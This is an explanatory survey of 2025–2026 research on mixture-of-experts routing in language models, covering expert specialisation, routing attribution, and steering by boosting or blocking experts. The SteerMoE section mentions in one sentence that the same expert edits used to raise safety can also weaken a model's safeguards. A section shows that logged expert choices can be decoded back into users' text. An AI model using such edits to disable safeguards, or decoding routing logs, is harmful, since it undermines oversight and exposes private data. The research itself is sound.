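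The number format can also make rounding depend on the batch. A 4-bit format needs scaling factors to fit values into its small range, and if several tokens share a factor, one token's values affect the rounding of another's. RadixArk avoids this in its NVFP4 recipe by giving each token its own scaling. Neither measure makes two different engines agree, since each may still add in its own order. To agree, both engines would need to use the same order of operations and round at the same points.

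## What predicts which expert a token goes to

Researchers can record which experts a model routes each token to, then check what the tokens sent to one expert have in common. Studies from 2026 disagree about whether experts specialize by subject, such as medicine or computer code, partly because they extract different variables and partly because they define "specialist" differently.

### One subject or a mixture

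*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) argues that a typical expert handles a collection of narrow, largely unrelated features of text. Text contains far more of these features, such as words for injuries or names of electronic parts, than a layer has experts, so most experts must handle several. If the router gave each expert related features, each expert would cover a broader subject.

Lasy and colleagues give two reasons to expect a single expert to handle unrelated categories. Categories that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Training also penalises uneven loads, and if a batch covers only a few subjects, the router can even out the load only by spreading each subject over many experts. The second reason looks weak for OLMoE, whose training batches hold four million tokens, unless the penalty is applied to smaller parts of each batch.

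The features used to test the idea came from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a residual-stream vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable pattern in the text. The list for gpt-oss-20b has 131,072 features, of which about 64 or 128 are active on each token, depending on the version. The list for OLMoE-1B-7B has 32,768, with 32 active. These SAEs read the stream before each layer's attention step, so they don't capture what attention adds before the router reads the stream.

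Lasy and colleagues recorded which experts the router chose for about a million tokens. They then trained a classifier for each expert to predict from the active features whether the router would choose that expert. They measured success by F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that combines precision (the share of predicted tokens that did go to the expert) and recall (the share of the expert's tokens that the classifier found).

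| Basis of the prediction | OLMoE-1B-7B, layer 11 | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.564 | 0.296 |
| Current and previous token | 0.633 | 0.356 |
| Largest entries of the residual stream | 0.666 | 0.586 |
| Largest principal components of the stream | 0.680 | 0.536 |
| SAE features | 0.740 | 0.730 |

The last three rows use the same vectors and the same number of non-zero values, so the advantage comes from the SAE's choice of features. However, SAE features scored lower than the largest stream entries (0.439 against 0.559) at layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b, where the SAE reproduces the stream least accurately. A low score can therefore result from a poor SAE even when the router is predictable.

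Lasy and colleagues next examined whether each expert's features belong together. For each expert, they picked the 20 features that most raised its router logit relative to the logit it had to exceed to be selected. In gpt-oss-20b, that is the fourth-highest logit among the other experts. They estimated each feature's effect from gradients, without changing the forward pass. They then had a language model describe each feature and grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

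An expert with a single subject should have all 20 of its features in one cluster, while 20 features placed at random would occupy about 16.6 clusters. Experts averaged 10.8 clusters in OLMoE's last layer and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. This rules out the strictest version of the one-subject view, but a subject as broad as medicine could cover several of the 50 clusters. The method may also raise the count, because it assigns each feature to at most one expert, which splits up groups of related features that several experts share.

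Lasy and colleagues used a simpler check that needs no SAE. They ran about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including code, legal texts and scientific papers, through gpt-oss-20b. For each expert, they divided each source's share of the expert's tokens by that source's share of all tokens. Most ratios were close to 1, but a few experts had much higher ratios for code or scientific papers.

### What an expert does at its peak

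Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, find experts much easier to describe than Lasy and colleagues do. They report that one expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and that one in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. The two teams agree that experts rarely cover a whole subject such as biology, but disagree about whether one short description can capture what an expert does.

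Herbst and colleagues extracted a different variable. They point out that an expert chosen by the router may still output a vector close to zero, so they ranked passages by the length of what the expert adds to the residual stream:

$$g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert.$$

This needs each expert's separate output, which a hook on the router doesn't provide. A language model read the 20 passages with the highest peaks and the vocabulary entries that the expert's output promoted most, then wrote a one-sentence label. Another model used the label to tell ten passages on which the expert was active from ten on which other experts were. Most labels scored above 0.8 in the tested layers of OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B.

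In a test by Lasy and colleagues, this labelling method averaged 0.305 on OLMoE and 0.383 on gpt-oss-20b. Their own method, which generates a longer description from 45 features per expert, averaged 0.602 and 0.492. Their test mixed 15 passages in which the router had chosen the expert with 85 in which it hadn't, and they gave the scoring model stricter instructions. Answering "yes" every time would score 0.26 on this test but 0.67 on the other study's balanced test, so the two studies' scores aren't comparable.

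The choice of test passages also affects a label's score. Suppose a label fits 30% of an expert's tokens, including all those where its output is strongest, and no other expert's tokens. Testing only on the passages with the strongest output gives the label a perfect F1. Testing on all the expert's tokens gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.3, for an F1 of 0.46. The expert has one role where its output is strongest, but several when every token counts equally. Neither score measures how much the expert's output on the other 70% of its tokens matters to the model.

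The longer descriptions can be so broad that they match a lot of text. For example, the one for an expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b covers bruises and other injuries, code and formal notation, the ends of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. With one of the two SAE versions, precision on gpt-oss-20b was 0.47, so more than half of the passages that the scoring model matched to an expert had not gone to it.

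Herbst and colleagues also wrote sentences to trigger particular experts, using 30 experts from OLMoE. In most cases the intended expert was among its layer's eight largest contributors to the logit of the expected word. OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts on each token, so this shows little more than that the router chose the expert, though it did so more often than the 12.5% expected by chance. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, but an average expert is idle on 87.5% of tokens anyway. Herbst and colleagues describe this evidence as causal, but they calculated the contributions from ordinary runs and did not remove any expert.

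They also sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the tokens each expert reads and promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers, the promoted tokens differed far more with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as a sign that the experts perform narrow tasks. Part of that gap comes from the method, because splitting clusters more finely can only raise such a measure. The measure also rises sharply towards the last layers when the number of clusters is fixed, which is better evidence.

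### A score for domain experts

Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, answer yes for ten models with between 3.8 billion and 120 billion parameters. They first use gradients to find the tokens in a set of questions that most affect the model's loss, and call the top 15–50% domain-specific and the rest common. Each expert $e$ then gets a score for the domain $D$:

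$$P(e \mid D)\,\bigl[P(\text{specific} \mid e) - P(\text{common} \mid e)\bigr].$$

The first factor is how often the expert runs on text from the domain. The term in brackets compares the share of the expert's tokens that are specific with the share that are common. Both terms can be computed from which experts the router chose, so a hook on the router is enough to measure them.

The formula doesn't compare the domain with any other, so an expert that runs equally often on mathematics, law and cookery could come first for all three. The score can also favour experts that rarely run. If 15% of tokens count as specific, the bracketed term is negative for an average expert, and multiplying it by a small frequency brings the score closer to zero. For example, an expert that runs on 20% of tokens, 30% of them specific, scores 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.7) = −0.08. One that runs on 1% of tokens, 15% of them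 specific, scores −0.007 and ranks higher.

The study's main evidence is an intervention in which Do and colleagues multiplied the router's weight for the top-scoring expert by three. Accuracy on mathematics questions rose in all ten models, by 3% to 45% of its original value. This shows that favouring the expert can help, but showing that the score had picked out a specialist would require boosting a random expert by the same amount for comparison. An expert that helps with mathematics may also do many other things, so the result doesn't contradict Lasy and colleagues.

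### Specialised neurons in mixed experts

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile these findings by looking at the neurons inside each expert. For each neuron, they combined its activation, the expert's gate weight and the length of the neuron's output weight vector. They did this for six models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE, on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code.

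The top 6.25% of neurons for a domain overlapped by 58–74% between two samples of text from that domain, but by only 15–24% between domains. Random sets would overlap by about 6%. The neurons in the top 6.25% for only one domain were concentrated in certain experts. On average, 13–23% of a layer's experts held 66–83% of a domain's exclusive neurons, though most of these experts also held neurons for other domains.

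On new text, the router gave experts rich in a domain's neurons a share of its choices that was 4 to 26 percentage points larger for that domain than for the others. Within a layer, the median correlation between an expert's richness in a domain's neurons and the router's preference for it ranged from 0.37 to 0.67 across models. Some of this correlation is built in, because a neuron's total grows each time its expert runs. When Zhou and colleagues divided the totals by how often each expert ran, the medians fell to between 0.16 and 0.38.

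An expert can therefore favour one domain and still serve several. The large shifts in routing that Zhou and colleagues found are compatible with the ratios near 1 that Lasy and colleagues found in gpt-oss-20b. Lasy and colleagues looked at every pairing of expert and source, whereas Zhou and colleagues first selected the experts rich in a domain's neurons. Zhou and colleagues also used other models, and the size of the shift varied a lot between them.

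### Splitting the router's input

The studies so far relate routing to the text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, relate it to earlier parts of the model. Their method relies on the residual stream being a running total. When it reaches the router in layer $\ell$, the stream is the sum of the token's embedding $e$, the attention outputs $a_c$ up to and including that layer, and the MoE outputs $m_c$ of the layers before it:

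$$h' = e + \sum_{c=1}^{\ell} a_c + \sum_{c=1}^{\ell-1} m_c.$$

As before, let $W'$ be the router matrix with the normalisation weights folded in, and $r$ the root mean square of $h'$. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the sum of the products, so the router logits split in the same way:

$$s = \frac{W'h'}{r} = \frac{W'e}{r} + \sum_{c=1}^{\ell} \frac{W'a_c}{r} + \sum_{c=1}^{\ell-1} \frac{W'm_c}{r}.$$

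Because $r$ depends on the whole sum, removing one part would change the scale of all the others. Li and colleagues therefore fix $r$ at its value from the actual run, so the parts add up exactly to the recorded logits. This is a mild assumption for a router that ranks experts by their logits or by a softmax, since $r$ affects the gate weights but not the order of the experts. If the router adds a correction bias, a different $r$ could also change which experts it chooses.

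Hooks on the attention and MoE blocks capture every term in these sums. An MoE output is itself a sum with one term per chosen expert, and an attention output is a sum with one term per head.

To measure a part's influence, Li and colleagues take the variance of its contributions across the experts. A part that adds the same amount to every logit has no effect on the choice, however large that amount is. Suppose a layer has three experts and chooses one:

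| Part | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| Attention output | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Earlier MoE output | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.140 |
| Router logits | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.127 |

The attention output contributes most to each logit, but removing it would leave the order unchanged. Without the earlier MoE output, the layer would choose expert 1 instead of expert 2. The variances don't add up to the total, because one part can partly cancel another.

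Li and colleagues applied this to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B, using the first 32 tokens of texts from C4, a collection of web pages. They reported the first token of each text separately because it behaved differently. In OLMoE, the embedding strongly influenced the first two MoE layers, but its influence then faded quickly. After the first four layers, earlier MoE outputs usually had more influence than attention outputs. This broad pattern held in the other models, with some exceptions in the lowest and highest layers.

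A few experts had an outsized influence. In OLMoE, two layers stood out, each because of a single expert (expert 9 in layer 1 and expert 14 in layer 4). In Qwen3, expert 92 in layer 2 had the strongest influence on all the layers after it, while expert 68 in layer 1 mainly affected the next layer. Some of these experts were already known to produce extremely large outputs, which fits the method, since doubling a part's size quadruples its variance. Size alone doesn't explain their influence, though, because DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has experts with extreme outputs, and they did not rank near the top.

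As a check, Li and colleagues zeroed the contribution of each layer-1 expert in OLMoE in turn and re-ranked the experts in layers 5, 10 and 15. Removing expert 9's contribution changed the ranks of the originally chosen experts far more than removing any other expert's. This check recalculates the rankings from recorded scores. Actually removing expert 9 would also change the outputs of the layers in between, which would change the later logits too.

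The comparison between MoE and attention outputs has the same limitation, because the method counts only direct contributions. If attention in layer 3 brings in information about an earlier word in the sentence and an expert in that layer processes it, the method attributes the expert's output to the MoE layer. So the larger share for MoE outputs doesn't mean that context has little effect on routing.

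### Recovering the text from expert numbers

Nuriyev and Kulp did the reverse and predicted the text from the routing. They ran gpt-oss-20b on 100 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, split into 32-token pieces. For each token, they recorded only which four experts the router chose in each of the 24 layers, without logits or gate weights. They then trained networks to recover the tokens from these choices and tested them on 10 million other tokens.

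A small network given one token's route at a time identified the correct token 63.1% of the time. A transformer given the routes of all 32 tokens together reached 91.2%, and the correct token was among its top ten predictions 94.8% of the time. Some of the improvement probably comes from regularities in language, because the transformer can use neighbouring tokens to resolve ambiguous cases.

The number of possible routes makes this result less surprising. Four experts out of 32 can form 35,960 different sets, so one layer can carry at most

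$$\log_2 \binom{32}{4} \approx 15.1 \text{ bits}.$$

Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes about 17.6 bits, so the expert choices in two layers could in principle be enough. The choices in all 24 layers could carry up to 363 bits. Nuriyev and Kulp estimated the information in each layer from how often each set of experts occurred, and the estimates summed to 206 bits. The true total is lower because some of the information is repeated across layers, and much of it is about the context rather than the token itself.

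Lasy and colleagues found that the current token was a poor predictor of the experts used in layer 12 of the same model, with an F1 of 0.296. The two results are compatible. A word can take many routes in different sentences, so the word alone doesn't determine the route, but few other words may take each of those routes. The full list of experts can therefore identify the word even if a single expert handles many unrelated features.

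Sharing a log of each token's expert numbers can reveal the text. Nuriyev and Kulp recommend protecting such logs as carefully as the tokens themselves. vLLM's routing arrays contain this information for both prompts and answers. An attacker needs examples of text paired with routes to train a decoder, and anyone can generate them with an open-weight model. Replacing some of the expert numbers with random ones made recovery less accurate but did not prevent it, so the routing disagreements that rounding causes are unlikely to offer much protection.

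Nuriyev and Kulp's main results cover only short pieces of text, with all 24 layers visible and a decoder trained on the same model. They did not test whether a decoder works on another model, or how accuracy changes when some layers are missing.

Recovering tokens from DeepSeek-V4's hash-routed layers may not even require a trained decoder. Choosing six of 256 experts allows about 370 billion possible sets, and the vocabulary has only 129,280 entries. If the published table assigns sets more or less at random, nearly every entry has its own set, and looking up the set from one such layer would reveal the token.

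### Frequent use and need

It is tempting to conclude that an expert which often runs on mathematics is the model's mathematics expert. Suppose the router sends it 30% of tokens in mathematical text and 10% of all other tokens. That is a strong preference. But if mathematics makes up 2% of the text, its share of the expert's tokens is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.30}{0.02 \times 0.30 + 0.98 \times 0.10} \approx 5.8\%.$$

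The other 94% of what the expert processes is unrelated to mathematics. Lasy and colleagues similarly note that an expert that often runs on Spanish may still have many other roles.

Mathematical text is full of digits and brackets, so an expert that seems to prefer mathematics may be responding to those characters instead. An expert that responds to digits would run just as often on other text with as many digits, such as invoices, so comparing its routing on such text and on mathematics would separate the two explanations. Li and colleagues found that the embeddings' contributions to the router logits grouped largely by part of speech, so surface features like these are worth checking, especially in the early layers.

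Even if the router does send mathematics tokens disproportionately to one expert, that doesn't show that the model needs that expert to process them. The expert's output may be small, as Herbst and colleagues warn, or the other chosen experts may compute nearly the same thing. A large output doesn't prove that the expert is needed either, since later layers may not use it.

How often a token is routed to an expert can be an unreliable guide to how useful that expert is. In gpt-oss-20b, Do and colleagues boosted the experts that scored highest for biology, using a score based partly on how often each expert runs. Boosting the top five lowered accuracy on biology questions from 76.4% to 73.6%, and boosting the top ten lowered it to 73.3%. Boosting the top 20 raised it above the baseline, to 78.7%. If the score reliably ranked experts by their value for biology, boosting only the top five should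 have been the least likely to lower accuracy.

Boosting an expert also can't show that the model needs it, since a model may improve when it uses an expert more and still perform adequately without it. To show that an expert is needed for mathematics, a researcher has to switch it off and find that accuracy on mathematics falls further than it does after switching off another expert that receives as many tokens.

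## Changing the routing to test what experts do

A researcher can test what an expert does by changing the routing during the forward pass, without changing the model's weights, and measuring how the output changes. But "switching off" an expert can mean several different edits, with different outputs.

### Where the edit goes

The layer with the logits 2, 1, 0 and −1 keeps two experts and renormalises their gate weights. A researcher might want to remove expert 2 or bring in expert 3.

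| Edit | Experts that run | Gate weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 2 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| Before selection, lower expert 2's logit below all the others | 1 and 3 | 0.88, 0.12 |
| Before selection, raise expert 3's logit just above the highest | 1 and 3 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| After selection, swap expert 2 for expert 3 and recompute the weights from the original logits | 1 and 3 | 0.88, 0.12 |
| After selection, swap expert 2 for expert 3 and keep the old weights | 1 and 3 | 0.73, 0.27 |
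| After selection, set expert 2's gate weight to zero | 1 | 0.73 |
| After selection, set expert 2's gate weight to zero and renormalise | 1 | 1.00 |

Lowering expert 2's logit lets expert 3 replace it, so the experiment measures the difference between experts 2 and 3. Setting expert 2's gate weight to zero removes only its contribution, but the layer's gate weights then total 0.73, which never happens in normal use. Renormalising restores the total by increasing expert 1's weight.

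Four of the edits run experts 1 and 3, but expert 3's weight ranges from 0.12 to 0.50. Raising expert 3's logit above the highest therefore both makes it run and gives it as much weight as the router's original top choice. In a DeepSeek-style router, a researcher can separate these effects by editing only the selection score, because the gate weights come from the unedited affinities.

A smaller boost can have different effects on different tokens. Half a standard deviation of the four logits is about 0.56. Adding that to expert 3's logit changes nothing, because expert 2's logit of 1 is still higher. Adding it to expert 2's logit keeps the same experts but raises expert 2's gate weight from 0.27 to 0.39. Recording the experts and weights afterward shows what the edit changed.

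### Steering other languages towards English routing

Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, began with a correlation and then tested it with an edit. They ran translations of the same texts in English and 12 other languages through OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE and gpt-oss-20b. For each text and layer, they averaged the router's probabilities over all tokens, which avoids having to match words between languages. With $q$ for the English average, $q'$ for the translation's and $m$ for the midpoint of the two, they measured the divergence

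$$D = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q'\,\|\,m)}{\log n - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(H(q) + H(q')\bigr)}.$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is higher when the router spreads its probability over more experts. Routers concentrate their probability on fewer experts in later layers, and the denominator corrects for this.

Routing divergence from English was usually high in the first and last layers and low in the middle. In the middle layers, it was lower for languages the model understood better, as measured by its accuracy on reading questions about the same texts. The correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.95 to −0.80 in OLMoE's middle layers, but only from −0.60 to −0.40 in gpt-oss-20b's. Related languages also had similar routing, which explains a small part of the pattern.

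A model could have both poor accuracy and unusual routing in a language that was rare in its training data, without one causing the other. To test for a causal link, Bandarkar and colleagues found experts that the router chose much more often on English mathematics problems than on general English text. They then raised those experts' logits while the model answered mathematics questions in other languages. They did the same for medicine. Before the softmax, they either added half a standard deviation to the logit or set it to the highest value in the layer, depending on the model and task.

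| Model | Layers steered | Experts boosted for mathematics | Accuracy in mathematics | Experts boosted for medicine | Accuracy in medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8–35 of 48 | 22 | 76.4% → 78.0% | 23 | 68.2% → 69.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 8–17 of 32 | 12 | 57.5% → 58.9% | 2 | 57.8% → 58.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4–19 of 24 | 9 | 68.9% → 71.5% | 6 | 63.8% → 64.5% |

The accuracies are averages over ten languages for mathematics and 14 for medicine, excluding English. Results for single languages varied widely. In mathematics, accuracy rose by 9.6 points for Swahili in gpt-oss-20b and fell by 4.4 points for Thai in Qwen3. Each language had only 250 mathematics questions, so a gain of 1.6 points is four more correct answers, and the averages are more reliable than the result for any one language.

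Mathematics accuracy in English fell slightly in all three models, by 0.4 to 2.4 points. If these experts made any model better at mathematics, accuracy in English should have risen too. This fits the explanation that the router already uses them well in English but too little in other languages, although the models also had less room to improve in English.

The location of the edit mattered more than its strength. Steering layers slightly outside the middle range lowered accuracy, and boosting multilingual experts in the first and last layers as well tended to cancel the gains. Switching experts off never helped. In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) also steered middle layers towards experts that dominant languages use. They report consistent gains, particularly between related languages.

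### SteerMoE

The SteerMoE project finds experts by comparing pairs of prompts. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, wanted models to answer from a supplied document instead of from memory. They gave each model the same question with and without a passage containing the answer, and counted how often the router chose each expert on the question's tokens. An expert's score is the difference between its two activation rates,

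$$\Delta_i = \frac{A_i}{N} - \frac{A'_i}{N'},$$

where $A_i$ is the number of tokens sent to expert $i$ with the passage present, $N$ is the total number of question tokens, and $A'_i$ and $N'$ are the same counts without the passage.

A difference in selection rates is less sensitive to rare events than a ratio. Suppose each set has a million tokens. An expert selected for one token in the first set and 50 in the second has a ratio of 50 but a difference of only 0.00005. An expert selected for 10,000 tokens in the first set and 50,000 in the second has a ratio of five and a difference of 0.04, and is a much better candidate for steering.

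To favour the document, Fayyaz and colleagues raised the scores of the experts with the most positive differences to just above the layer's highest score, and lowered the scores of those with the most negative differences to just below its lowest. The model then selected experts and recomputed the gate weights as usual. They converted the logits to log-probabilities before the edit, which makes no difference for a softmax router. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they lowered the scores of 500 of the 6,144 experts and raised none.

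Three of their six models show the range of results:

| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B | gpt-oss-120b | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that contradict each other | 28% → 45% | 74% → 88% | 52% → 55% |
| Document without the answer | 47% → 59% | 37% → 43% | 49% → 28% |
| Altered facts, FaithEval | 52% → 57% | 35% → 42% | 64% → 68% |
| Altered facts, CF-TriviaQA | 81% → 85% | 52% → 64% | 71% → 79% |
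| Altered facts, MQuAKE | 81% → 97% | 83% → 97% | 47% → 74% |
| Ordinary reading questions (control) | 95% → 95% | 95% → 98% | 95% → 88% |

Accuracy rose in 25 of 30 cases across the six models and five tests of faithfulness. The largest gain was 27 points, for Mixtral on MQuAKE. But the same edit lowered Mixtral's score by 21 points when the document didn't contain the answer and the correct response was to say that the question is unanswerable. The edit may have made Mixtral more likely to take an answer from the document whether or not it had one.

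Putting a passage before the question also makes the text longer and moves the question later, so some of the selected experts may respond to length or position rather than to the presence of the answer. Pairs with an irrelevant passage of the same length would help to separate these effects.

Fayyaz and colleagues used the same method to make responses safer, by comparing the routing on safe and unsafe replies. They report gains of up to 20 points in the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR. For example, Mixtral's share of safe responses to 100 harmful instructions rose from 66% to 80%, although several other models had little room to improve. All six models still answered 100 harmless requests that contained alarming-sounding verbs, so the gains did not come from refusing everything. The same kind of edit can also weaken a model's safeguards.

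### Better routes on difficult tokens

The steering studies change the routing of many tokens at once. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, changed the experts for one token in one layer at a time to test whether the router had made a good choice. They took reasoning that led to a verified correct answer, then sampled 32 alternative expert sets for each token. Each set had as many experts as the original, so it used the same amount of compute, and was drawn from the 32 experts with the highest router scores. They recomputed the gate weights, ran the rest of the model, and recorded the probability of the token that actually came next, where a higher probability means a lower loss.

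They sorted the tokens by their average probability under the alternative routes. In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, on difficult mathematics problems, the results were:

| | Confident (above 0.9) | Ambiguous (0.5–0.9) | Fragile (0.5 or below) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Probability with the original route | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best route tried | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
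| Original route is the best | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

Routing hardly affected confident tokens, but on fragile ones the best route raised the probability by about 20 points. The gain was smaller in Qwen3's first layer (11.4 points) and a middle layer (12.8 points). In the last layer of the other models, it was 11.8 points for gpt-oss-20b, 20.8 for OLMoE and 24.9 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

These gains overstate what a better router could achieve. Yoon and colleagues picked the best of 33 routes after seeing the next token, so some route would look better even if the differences were pure chance. They also acknowledge that the next token may have been a lucky sample. The original route was among the best ten on 36.7% of fragile tokens, against the 30% expected from a random ranking, so it seems roughly average on these tokens.

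Yoon and colleagues trace the weakness to training. With $C$ for the loss on the next token, the gradient for the router logit of a chosen expert $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = g_j\,\nabla_y C \cdot \bigl(E_j(x) - y\bigr),$$

and for every expert outside the chosen set it is zero. Training can therefore adjust the weights of the experts that ran, but it never learns how an unchosen expert would have done on that token. The usual balancing methods spread the load without comparing losses, so they don't supply this information either.

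Yoon and colleagues then trained a router on the missing comparisons. For each token with a probability below about 90%, they sampled other routes. If the best of these had a lower loss than the current route, they raised the scores of the experts that only the better route used and lowered the scores of the experts that only the current route used. They updated only the last layer's router, which holds less than 0.001% of Qwen3's parameters, and trained it on about 2,000 correct solutions.

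They then tested Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b on problems from two other mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, with ordinary top-k routing. The share of problems solved at least once in $K$ attempts rose slightly for most values of $K$. Yoon and colleagues treat this as a sign that the router could select better routes, not as a practical way to improve a model.

The paper's own breakdown explains the gain less clearly. On the original model's answers, the new router picked the best route for 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6%, but the average probability of fragile tokens fell from 37.5% to 35.0%. Some tokens moved between categories, which complicates the comparison. The average probability across all three categories stayed just under 90%. Training the same router on the same solutions with the ordinary loss would show how much the route comparisons contributed.

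### Unusual combinations of experts

Forcing or blocking experts can produce combinations that never occurred in training. The output may then change because later layers receive unfamiliar inputs, rather than because of what those experts normally do. Fayyaz and colleagues found that fluency fell much sooner when they forced experts in than when they blocked them. Most models they tested run fewer than 20% of their experts on a token, so a forced expert takes one of a few places, while blocking an expert leaves many others available.

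The usual control is to make the same edit to random experts. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) used this control in *Routes of Reasoning*, a study of models that keep checking an answer they have already found. They used a language model to label each sentence of reasoning, found experts that the router chose more often during planning, and blocked them with SteerMoE's edit. This shortened the output in all 16 combinations of four models and four benchmarks, by a median of 30.4%, and accuracy never fell by more than half a point. Blocking the same number of random experts made the output longer in 14 of the 16 combinations.

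Blocking an equal number of random experts as a control may not disturb the routing by the same amount. An average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B runs on 6.25% of tokens, so blocking 200 random ones displaces about 12.5 of the 384 expert choices made for each token. If the 200 planning experts each ran on 20% of tokens, blocking them would displace 40. A stricter control would block random experts from the same layers whose activation rates are similar to those of the planning experts.

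Researchers can also limit how unusual the new combinations are. Yoon and colleagues sampled only from the 32 highest-scoring experts, which excludes three quarters of the experts in each Qwen3 layer. The limit excludes none in gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer, although their sampling still favours experts with high scores.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether it matters when the planning experts are blocked. They split the reasoning of Qwen3.6, a newer model, at its first answer and blocked the experts either only before or only after that point. Blocking them before the first answer barely changed the length of that part of the reasoning, from 441 tokens to 422, whereas blocking them afterwards shortened the output as much as blocking them throughout. If blocking caused general damage to the model's reasoning, it should have affected the earlier part as well.

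### Compensation by other experts

When a researcher blocks an expert, another one takes its place and may do nearly the same job. Fayyaz and colleagues expect this to be common, because balanced training encourages experts with overlapping abilities. If two experts are interchangeable, blocking either one changes little, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model needs neither. Blocking both would reveal the mistake, so experiments should block groups of similar experts as well as single ones.

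Setting an expert's gate weight to zero prevents another expert from replacing it in the same layer, but later routers can still respond to the change. Routing replay can hold their choices fixed. If blocking an expert has a much larger effect with replay than without it, the later routers were probably compensating. Replay can also create unusual combinations, so the experiment needs a control that makes the same edit to random experts.

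A model's behaviour can also change to compensate for blocked experts. When Wang and colleagues blocked the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B associated with restating earlier results, the model derived those results again and did more checking. Blocking the experts associated with reflection reduced expressions of doubt in the output, but the output became 5% longer because the rounds of checking continued. An expert's association with a behaviour therefore doesn't predict what will happen when that expert is blocked, and Wang and colleagues accept that the associations they found don't on their own establish what an expert controls.

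### Choosing experts and testing them on separate data

A large model has thousands of experts, and a researcher who tries many sets of experts, strengths and layers on the same questions will probably find a combination that improves the score by chance. Researchers can avoid this by choosing all three on development questions and fixing them before the test. Wang and colleagues did this for every benchmark. For AICrypto, a cryptography test, they used the experts chosen on mathematics problems, and the output still became 30% to 63% shorter.

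Fayyaz and colleagues likewise identified their document experts with one set of questions and tested them on others. Bandarkar and colleagues identified their experts with separate data, but tuned the activation threshold and the strength of the edit for each model. The gains were one or two points, so tuning on the test questions could account for part of them. A replication should choose those settings using other questions before running the test.
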